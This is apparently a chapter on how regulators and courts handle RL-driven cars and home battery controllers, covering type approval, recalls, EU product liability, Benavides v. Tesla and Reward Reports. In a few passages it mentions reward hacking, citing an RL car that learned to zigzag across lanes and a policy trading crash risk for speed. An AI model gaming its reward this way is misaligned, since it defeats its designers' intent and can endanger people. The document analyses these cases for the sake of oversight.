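In the United States, manufacturers certify that their cars meet federal safety standards. NHTSA doesn't approve car models in advance, though it can check them later and order recalls. The standards cover areas such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but they include no test of how well a Level 2 system steers or plans a path.

Tesla's Cybercab, a driverless car with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, is a difficult case for this system. It began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla had certified that the cars met every applicable standard. The agency opened an audit the day service began, when passengers were already riding in the cars, partly to find out how far the certification depended on deciding that some standards didn't apply to such a car.

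The EU, Britain, Japan and many other countries use type approval under a 1958 United Nations agreement. The manufacturer submits each model to a national authority, which reviews documents and test results before sale, and the other countries generally accept its decision. Strawn and Sokol call this kind of advance assessment licensing. They contrast it with a sandbox, in which a regulator supervises the use of a technology that the law might otherwise ban.

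UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems. The car must monitor whether the driver is paying attention, give increasingly urgent warnings, and disable the system for a driver whose attention repeatedly lapses. After sale, the manufacturer must report dangerous events to the approval authority. A document from the Council of the EU lists further amendments to the regulation for a UN meeting in June 2026.

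At that meeting, governments also voted for a regulation on driverless systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls it part of the first global rules of their kind, but it was not yet in force in December 2026. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, which will become Regulation 185 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It can therefore take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

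Regulation 185 relies on many of the methods in the previous section. Japan's representative explained that it depends more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. This suits a learned policy, since no short list of tests could represent every situation it will meet. It also makes approval depend on how well the authority can challenge a manufacturer's argument. The motoring federation FIA warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* against treating the rules as proof that the technology works.

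The United States and China are not parties to the 1958 agreement. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a parallel text designed for countries with other certification systems. The text requires the same main elements, including virtual, track and road tests, but a country has to write them into its own law before they become binding.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised car drives, and withholding safety information from the government can be a crime. A person in the driving seat is not liable for offences that result from how the car drives itself. Drivers of Level 2 cars, who must supervise the car, do not get this protection, but the Act restricts advertising that could make a supervised car sound self-driving.

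China approves each vehicle model before sale. In September 2025, its industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems that includes tests of their driving and driver monitoring.

| Rules | Who decides before sale | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US federal safety standards | The manufacturer | In force |
| UN Regulation 171, Level 2 | A national authority | In force since September 2024 |
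| UN Regulation 185, driverless | A national authority | Objection period runs to January 2027 |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | The government | Law since May 2024, full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |
| China's draft standard, Level 2 | The industry ministry | Draft of September 2025, with a proposed start in 2027 |

### Training methods and updates

None of these rules requires or forbids RL. A manufacturer can gain approval under Regulation 171 for a policy trained by RL, imitation or both, though an authority could ask about the reward function when reviewing the safety case. Leaving the training method open is reasonable because passengers care more about how the car drives than how it was trained. But a reviewer who doesn't know what the training rewarded will find it harder to guess where reward hacking might have occurred.

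UN Regulation 156 requires a manufacturer to record which software each car runs, assess whether an update affects anything an authority has approved, and seek a new or extended approval if it does. Retraining can alter behaviour the update was not meant to change, so a cautious manufacturer would have to repeat most of the original tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the UN working group on driverless systems still had "system updates and thresholds" on its task list in May 2026.

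In February 2025, China told manufacturers to file software updates with the authorities before sending them to cars. If Momenta retrained the policy in its 800,000 cars, the carmakers would have to file the update first. An American manufacturer can send a new policy to every customer without asking permission, as long as the car still meets federal standards.

### Crash reports and recalls

NHTSA's main source of information about vehicles after they are sold is its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021 and amended in 2025. A company must report a crash if a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, or deployed an airbag. The 30-second rule means such a crash must be reported even if the driver took over just before impact.

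Companies can ask NHTSA to keep some details confidential, including the software version and the description of the crash. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports that recent filings added three fatal crashes in which Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (FSD) was engaged, and questions how much the public can learn from redacted records. Drivers must supervise both systems, though FSD is more capable. "Engaged" means only that the system was on. Without the description, an outsider can't tell whether the system caused the crash, failed to prevent it or had no part in it.

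NHTSA can also investigate possible defects and press for a recall if it concludes that a defect creates an unreasonable risk. In October 2025 it opened a preliminary evaluation of 2.88 million Teslas with FSD after 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) describes six crashes in which a car entered a junction on a red light. NHTSA treats the software's behaviour in such cases as a possible defect even though the driver also failed to stop the car. An earlier investigation, from October 2024, covered about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in poor visibility.

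A recall may consist entirely of a software update. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot's checks on driver attention might not prevent misuse. It sent the cars an update with more warnings. Four months later, after further crashes in updated cars, NHTSA began examining whether the update was good enough.

Waymo's school-bus recall shows the difficulty most clearly, although it concerns a driverless system. Its cars had been passing school buses that were stopped with red lights flashing. According to Anews' *US safety regulator opens probe following reports of burn injuries* (2026), Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025 and filed the recall on 10 December, but most of the violations NHTSA identified in its first investigation came after the update. On 6 November 2026, the agency opened a review of 2,895 cars to find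 out why the violations had continued.

A recall of a driving policy needs a test result showing that the behaviour has changed, such as no violations in several thousand recorded encounters with stopped buses. A mechanic can complete an ordinary recall by confirming that a car has its new part, but installing new software on every Waymo didn't prove that the cars behaved differently. By the rule of 3/*n*, 3,000 independent and typical encounters without a violation would put the violation rate below about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence.

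Members of the public can start the process too. In September 2026, a petitioner sent NHTSA three video links as evidence that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records four complaints and no crashes. The agency agreed to assess the petition, which doesn't mean it accepts the claim.

### Home batteries before and after sale

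The rules for home batteries apply mostly to hardware. In Britain, an installer can connect an inverter of up to 3.68 kW on an ordinary single-phase supply and tell the grid company afterwards, but needs permission first for a larger one. The decision depends on the inverter's rating and protective settings. A manufacturer that replaces its fixed control rules with an RL policy doesn't have to tell the grid company, even though the battery may then charge and discharge at quite different times.

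Britain and Germany have rules that address the danger of many homes acting at once. British car chargers must by default delay each scheduled start by a random time of up to ten minutes, so that a whole street doesn't switch on together. In Germany, when a local cable is overloaded, a grid company can temporarily reduce the power that newer chargers, heat pumps and batteries draw, but must normally leave at least 4.2 kW.

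The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, comes closer to addressing learning. It lists a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" among the factors to consider when judging its safety. The regulation fills gaps left by more specific product laws, so for a home battery it mainly covers risks that the electrical rules don't. It doesn't specify any test, and the manufacturer normally judges the product's safety itself.

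EU consumer law protects the buyer's money by requiring goods with built-in software to match the contract and perform as a buyer can reasonably expect, given the seller's advertising. The seller must also make sure the buyer receives the updates needed to keep the goods that way. EcoFlow therefore took a legal risk as well as a technical one when it advertised a 77.6% saving based on one simulation, whereas promising only "intelligent control" would have committed it to very little.

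In Britain, the Energy Act 2023 allows the government to license companies that control household devices remotely. The government has proposed licences for firms that manage car chargers, heating and batteries, with conditions on consumer protection and grid stability. The Act concerns signals sent to a device over a communications network, so a company running a policy from a server would need a licence, but the same policy running entirely on a controller in the home could probably operate without one. Either arrangement can put the same strain on a cable if a thousand homes use the same policy.

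### Is a home controller high-risk under the EU AI Act?

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The EU has postponed these requirements to December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. An RL policy counts as AI under the Act, but a short list of hand-written rules generally doesn't. A home EMS could be classed as high-risk.

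The list of sensitive uses includes AI that serves as a safety component in managing and operating the electricity supply. A controller that buys cheap power for one household doesn't protect that supply, so the list almost certainly doesn't cover it. The case is less clear for a company that controls 100,000 batteries at 3 kW each. Together they amount to 300 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station, and switching them all at once could disturb the grid. Even so, the list would cover the company's AI only if it counted as a safety component.

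The product route applies if the AI is a product covered by a list of EU laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an independent body to assess the product. The list includes the law on radio equipment, which covers an EMS with Wi-Fi, but manufacturers can usually assess such equipment themselves. The main electrical safety law for household equipment isn't on the list.

Under the Act, a safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep the policy separate from the overload protection. If a conventional safety layer and a breaker prevent overloads whatever the policy requests, a policy failure costs money but doesn't endanger anyone. It would be much harder to deny that the policy was a safety component if the manufacturer relied on it to keep the current below 40 amperes.

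Under the Act, a high-risk system that keeps learning in use doesn't need a fresh assessment for changes that the provider planned and had assessed before release. The maker of a controller that retrains every night could use this rule, but would have to describe in advance how far the policy could change.

Most of the AI Act's requirements do not apply directly to cars. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes future rules under the EU's vehicle-approval laws. Even a safety-critical driving policy is therefore regulated mainly through type approval.

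### Software and evidence in European liability law

A person injured by a defective product can claim against its maker without proving negligence. The EU replaced its 1985 law on such claims with a new Product Liability Directive, which national governments had to put into effect by 9 December 2026. The new directive covers products placed on the market after that date, so nearly every car and battery in use at the end of 2026 remains under the older rules.

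The new directive treats software as a product, whether it is supplied in a device or over the internet. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. A maker can't escape liability by showing that the defect appeared later if it came from an update, or the lack of a safety update, that was under the maker's control. If a policy learns dangerous behaviour in a customer's home, its developer would therefore have trouble avoiding liability by arguing that conditions in the home caused it.

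The rules on evidence matter just as much for a neural network. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

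A log that lets an engineer reproduce a decision would be obvious evidence to request, along with test results and the reward function. The presumptions also weaken the incentive to keep poor records, because a maker that can't say which version of its policy was running may find it hard to rebut a claim that the version running was at fault.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data. It doesn't cover a higher electricity bill.

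### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known American verdict on a supervised system concerns a crash near Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, on a two-lane rural road. The facts here come from the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), issued by the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida.

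Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. About a minute before the crash, the car displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake. McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but gave no audible warning and didn't brake. It ran through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

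Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact. At 62 mph, the car covers 46 metres in that time. Even if it had started braking at 6 m/s² as soon as the alert appeared, it would have hit the Tahoe at about 33 mph. The collision warning was designed to monitor up to 525 feet ahead. A warning at that distance would have given McGee 5.8 seconds' notice, and he needed roughly 4.3 seconds' notice to look up and stop.

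The order contains strong evidence against both McGee and Tesla. McGee accepted that watching the road was his job and that he would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. Experts for the victims conceded that he might have been just as distracted without Autopilot. Tesla's owner's manual described Autopilot's steering as a feature for motorways and similar roads, but the car let him use it elsewhere. The car had also locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention in the three months he had owned it. He often restarted Autopilot by pulling over and putting the car in park. Tesla's systems recorded this, but the company didn't significantly restrict his use.

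In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom allowed the claims of defective design and failure to warn against Tesla to go to trial. She dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). Earlier Autopilot trials had involved injured drivers or passengers. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that a jury had cleared Tesla in one case where the driver had been drinking, and that the Florida case was the first with a victim outside the car.

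In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who had already settled with the victims, responsible for the rest. According to the trade outlet CBT News, Tesla's compensatory damages were $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Together, these are 33% of the total compensatory damages of about $129 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

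Tesla (2025) asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. It argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, that the car wasn't defective and that Tesla had given extensive warnings. Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports.

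Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists the three features that the victims said the car should have had:

- a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads
- a camera to check that the driver was watching the road
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

None of these concerns how Tesla trained its software, and the case is not evidence that RL caused the crash.

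The Chamber argues that Florida law judges a 2019 car by the technology of 2019, when these features were uncommon. It adds that a car braking for objects outside its lane might brake needlessly and be hit from behind. That is a serious objection to the automatic braking feature. The Chamber's case is weaker for the other two features, a driver camera and restrictions on where the system works, because General Motors had sold a motorway system with both since 2017. Tesla's car already applied a lower speed limit away from motorways, so it could tell the roads apart. It is less certain that blocking Autopilot would have prevented this crash, since McGee could still have pressed the accelerator and dropped his phone.

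The victims replied in September 2026 that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that McGee had been misled about Autopilot (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Curley reported that Tesla was still asking the appeal court to set the verdict aside (2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The division of blame could therefore still change.

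Even if it stands, the 33% finding is one jury's judgement about one driver and one car, and it doesn't determine how fault would be divided in later crashes. How far such a division limits the victims' claim also depends on the jurisdiction. Under the new EU directive, a third party's contribution doesn't reduce what the maker of a defective product owes the victim. The maker would pay the full compensation and could then try to recover McGee's share from him or his insurer.

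### Judging conduct or outcomes

Economists describe the underlying problem as one of principal and agent. A principal, such as the owner of a firm, wants an agent, such as its manager, to act in a certain way but can't see everything the agent does. The principal can pay according to results or spend money on monitoring the agent. Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser, in *When Engineering Meets Economics*, apply this to self-driving cars. They class standard RL as control by outcomes, since training rewards results however the policy achieves them. They class imitation learning as control by behaviour.

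Designers can base control on behaviour when they can specify the right action in advance, as at a stop sign. When they can't, as when merging into traffic, they should base it on outcomes if they can measure the result easily. Di and colleagues add that a detailed reward makes this distinction less clear, because it scores behaviour on the way to the outcome.

Outcomes are easy to measure for a home battery, because a program can compare each bill with what it would have been under fixed rules. Deaths on the road are too rare to measure quickly, so a regulator that judged only outcomes would have to wait for people to die before it could act. Waymo's school-bus violations show why rules of conduct are useful for driving. NHTSA could act without waiting for a child to be hit, even though Waymo had a low rate of injury crashes.

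Conduct rules also have weaknesses. A car may avoid a crash by crossing a solid line, and Di and colleagues note that its maker would then have to justify breaking the law. A policy can also obey every written rule and still behave badly. They cite an experiment in which a car trained to regulate the speed of traffic learned to zigzag across the lanes instead, a behavior its designers hadn't thought to forbid.

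Liability attaches a price to outcomes, and the way a court divides responsibility affects what the maker will spend on safety. Suppose a driver camera costs *k* per car and reduces the expected harm from crashes by Δ*H*. A maker that thinks only of its costs will fit the camera if

$$s\,\Delta H > k$$

where *s* is the share of the harm it expects to pay for. If the camera costs $100 and prevents $200 of harm, society gains from it. A maker that pays 33% saves only $66 and leaves it out. It would need to pay at least half.

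Punitive damages can make up the difference. In Benavides, the $243 million awarded against Tesla is about 1.9 times the total compensation, so *s* was 1.9 for that crash. But many crashes never lead to a successful claim. If only one in five did, and each produced a similar award, the average *s* would be 0.38, still too low to justify the camera.

This calculation leaves out the Chamber's main objection, that large awards act as a tax on innovation. A maker can reduce its liability by removing driver assistance, and if the system prevents more crashes than it causes, removing it will leave people worse off. The objection would be stronger with good evidence that Level 2 systems reduce crashes. The verdict also punished the lack of specific safeguards, which a maker can add while keeping the system.

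If the maker had to pay all the damages, drivers would have less reason to watch the road. Letting the maker recover part of the money from a careless driver keeps some of that incentive, provided the driver or an insurer can pay.

Di and colleagues also suggest including the cost of liability in the RL reward, so that the policy learns to avoid actions likely to lead to claims. This would at least base the collision penalty on something other than the designer's guess. But as with any collision penalty, the policy could still accept a small risk of a crash in exchange for faster progress. Courts are also slow to determine the cost of liability. The Benavides verdict came more than six years after the crash, and a company will usually have replaced its policy many times in that period.

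### Reward Reports

Regulators and courts do not routinely see what an RL system was trained to maximise. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert et al., 2022) proposed a standard document to record it. A Reward Report states what the designers want the system to achieve, how the reward represents that aim, which people and institutions the system affects, and how the designers test it, and it includes a log of changes. The designers update the report after release because an RL system may alter the conditions in which it works.

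A Reward Report for the Brussels battery controller would have shown the low discount factor and the missing peak charge, so a reader who knew the tariff could have found both problems before the controller ran in a house. The report wouldn't have included the batteries' undocumented limits, because the researchers didn't know about them.

Gilbert and colleagues wrote sample reports themselves. The main one covers BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta, and others cover a game-playing program, film recommendations and a project that uses RL to smooth traffic, which has a similar purpose to the Nashville experiment. These examples show that the format can describe quite different systems, but not that companies will fill it in honestly or that regulators will read it. No maker of cars or home batteries appears to have published such a report for a product on sale.

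Companies have a reason to refuse to publish the full report, since a tuned reward may be a trade secret. They could give the full report to the approval authority and publish a shorter version with the aims, the known omissions and the dates of major changes. A regulator reviewing a safety case under Regulation 185 could ask for such a report without a change to the regulation.

### Who answers for a tripped breaker or a higher bill?

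Suppose an RL policy in an EU home charges the car and the battery together on a cold evening. The main breaker trips while the family is away, and €300 of food thaws in the freezer. In another home, the same policy does not trip the breaker but adds 90 cents a day to the bill, as RL did in Brussels. The table assumes the new product liability rules apply.

| | Breaker trips, €300 of food spoils | Bill rises by 90 cents a day |
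|---|---|---|
| Maker of the control software | Liable if the software was defective, for example because it ignored reactive power | Answers if it sold the product directly or guaranteed a saving |
| Maker of the battery | Liable if the battery was defective, for example because it stopped without warning | Usually not responsible |
| Installer | Answers for entering the wrong grid limit | Answers for entering the wrong tariff |
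| Company controlling the battery remotely | Answers for a careless command | Answers if its contract promises a saving |
| Owner | May lose part of the claim for overriding a limit | Bears whatever nobody else has promised |

The Brussels tests show how hard it can be to decide which of these parties is responsible. The safety layer's error about reactive power would be a software defect, while the undocumented battery behaviour would suggest that the battery's maker was responsible. Both problems could contribute to the same overload. European law allows the householder to claim the full loss from any maker whose defective product contributed to it, and leaves the companies to settle their shares. The old directive excluded property damage below €500, so the family couldn't have used it to claim for the freezer, but the new one has no such threshold.

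The householder has little to claim for if the breaker trips as intended and the house only loses power. But if the power cut harms someone who depends on medical equipment, the householder's lawyer would want the log of commands and the reason the installation had no protected supply for the equipment.

Whether the directive covers early battery wear may depend on who supplied the control policy. If a battery maker's own policy wears out its battery in five years, the directive doesn't cover the battery, because it excludes damage to the defective product itself. The owner has to rely on the warranty or consumer law. If the owner later added a policy from an unrelated company, the battery may count as separate property, and the owner could claim against that company.

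An increase of 90 cents a day adds €329 a year to the household's bill. The household could sue the seller if the product fell short of what was advertised, but would need to show what the bill would have been under fixed rules. Few people would pay an expert to prove a loss of that size. Across 10,000 homes, however, the same policy would cost €3.3 million a year, which is worth the attention of a consumer organisation or a regulator.

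A contract could settle most of these disputes in advance. Each month, the company would use the meter data to calculate what the household would have paid under the fixed rule, publish the method, and refund any loss above €10. The company would then also have a financial reason to notice a bad policy early, and the household would get the refund whether the cause was the reward, the forecast or an installer's wrong setting.
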